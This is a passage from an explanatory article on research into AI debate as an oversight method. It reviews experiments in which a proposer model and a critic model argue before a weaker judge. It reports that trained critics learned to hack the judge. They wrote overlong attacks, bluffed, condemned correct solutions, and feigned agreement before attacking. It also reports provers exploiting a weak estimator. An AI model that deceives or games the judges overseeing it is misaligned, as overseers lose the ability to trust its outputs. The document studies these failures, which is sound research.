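Brown-Cohen and Kenton intend to use only the proposer's first answer after training. The user then doesn't have to run the critic or the judge, but neither of them checks the answer the user receives. Someone who accepted every answer from the best debate-trained model would be wrong about a quarter of the time on problems like these. That rate is an average, and it doesn't limit the chance of error on any particular false claim. In the audit, the buyer would receive the report without an opponent to name contract 613, and would have to hope that training had made false reports rare. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest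 that developers could still run full debates on some answers to look for undesirable behaviour.

### Critics that fool the judge

A critic whose reward is 1 − r gains nothing by agreeing with a correct solution. The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested without training were free to agree. Kenton and colleagues' standard instructions also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but during training it learned to attack them. Completeness fails when the critic persuades the judge to reject a correct solution, and soundness fails when the proposer persuades the judge to accept a wrong one.

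In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The published results depend on limits of 50, 100 or 150 words for each critique, although the critic could reason privately at any length. Kenton and colleagues now expect that players in debate training will usually hack the judge unless the developer restricts them. A word limit is crude, since some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

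Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who should argue as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a critic may lie as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. The comparison works only if the judge can usually detect the lies. In the audit, an expert who reads the disputed contract correctly will reject a false accusation, so the critic gains nothing by making one. But if the critic can talk the expert into misreading a harmless clause, the reward trains it to do so.

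In a concurrent experiment, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, and the proposer's accuracy rose. But the critic learned to condemn almost every solution in strong language. When it had two turns, it would first agree that a solution looked correct and then attack it in its closing statement. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

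The proposer can improve even while this happens. In the earlier calculation, an honest attempt earned a reward of 0.72, and a trick that the critic had exposed earned 0.20. If the critic then persuades the judge to reject half of everything it would otherwise accept, the rewards fall to 0.36 and 0.10. The judge's verdicts become much less accurate, but an honest attempt still earns a higher reward than the trick. If the critic wins every time, both rewards fall to 0 and the proposer can't learn anything from them. That would explain why accuracy collapsed in the runs without a word limit.

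Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to task difficulty. The model Wells and colleagues trained could already solve and judge most of the problems in their experiment. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (fragments of words). The model in Kenton's experiment still had much to learn about both solving and judging.

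The word limit seems at least as important, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also took over the game when it had no limit, on the harder problems and with the more capable models. The judge's strength probably matters too. Wells and colleagues found that the critic's tactics succeeded more slowly against a stronger judge, and Kenton and colleagues' critic relied heavily on bluffing when they weakened the judge. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, since the critic did so in both experiments. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

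A further test by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge limits what a good critic can achieve. They kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic soon learned to recognise whether a solution was right, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. The theorems assume that an honest debater who knows the truth can convince the judge of it, and that was difficult with this judge.

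### Whether the critic needs training

Training two models against each other is expensive, so it helps to know how much of the benefit comes from just having a critic. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to separate the critic's effect from the effect of training by running an experiment without updating any model. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which came to more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read the arguments and judged how likely each solution was to be correct.

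The group could then calculate what would happen if each player submitted the best of several attempts. A best-of-ten critic, for example, picks whichever of ten critiques most lowers the judge's confidence. A best-of-ten proposer picks the solution that holds up best against such critiques. Choosing from more attempts roughly imitates more intensive training.

Without a critic, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy on programming problems, as in ordinary reward hacking, but raised it by about 20 points on visual puzzles. Adding a critic stopped the decline on programming problems and helped with formal proofs in Lean. Choosing the strongest critique instead of a random one made almost no difference. Replies raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

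The average hides differences between problems. One wrong program used a made-up formula for the expected length of a random walk. A weak critique found no error in it, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique tested the formula on a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a row and ends once it has visited both ends. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula gives 6 moves for this case, but the true average is 5, because the walk takes one move to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other. The stronger critique gave the average as 4, so it led the judge to the right verdict with a false calculation. On another problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find a real counterexample, and choosing the most persuasive critique lowered accuracy.

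A follow-up analysis in the comments found that additional critiques help mainly through averaging. If the judge scores a solution after each of ten ordinary critiques, the average is more reliable than any single score. Picking the most damaging of the ten critiques added little, except on programming problems with replies.

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, debate with critics that didn't learn was no better than training with a lone judge. Both results may be right. Choosing among 20 solutions can only find tricks that the proposer already uses occasionally, and it treats each problem separately. Thousands of training steps can turn a rare trick into a habit that works on every problem, and a critic that never changes may fail to counter it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such habits. Its main results also come from only 28 problems,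 chosen because Sonnet usually failed them.

The theorems require an opponent that finds the flaw if there is one. On Arcadia Alignment's problems, an ordinary critic often met this requirement, so the results don't show how much training would help on problems where such a critic misses the flaw.

### Prover-estimator debate in practice

Prover-estimator debate is meant to handle flaws that no critic can find by replacing the critic with an estimator that gives probabilities. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made what they describe as the first attempt to train models to use this protocol. The questions were about long stories and had several possible answers. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge at the end of each debate.

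The theory requires an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't tell from the truth. Guan and Hou trained theirs to minimise the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. An estimator that always says 50% scores 0.25. Their estimator's score fluctuated without clear improvement, and in the published example its probabilities stayed close to 50% even though it could read the story.

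The other assumptions failed too:

- The theory requires stable arguments, but the prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.
- It requires each side to respond well to the other, but the prover hardly changed during training and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero.
- It requires correct answers to the final questions, but the judging models gave noisy ones.

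Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't automatically produce strategies that models can learn. They consider this a structural problem and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment can't separate the two. Most of it used a model with one billion parameters, and they updated the prover only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in 100 iterations. Versions with three and eight billion parameters had similar trouble, but the largest needed four days for 120 iterations. Guan and Hou write in their summary that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the evidence for this is weak because the prover barely moved from its starting point.

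The theory also calls for zero-sum rewards, but Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on the judging models' verdicts on the sub-claims. They didn't measure obfuscation, and their debates were too shallow to test obfuscated arguments. They recommend first training an estimator on clear sub-claims with reliable answers, and letting the prover learn against it only once its probabilities are accurate.
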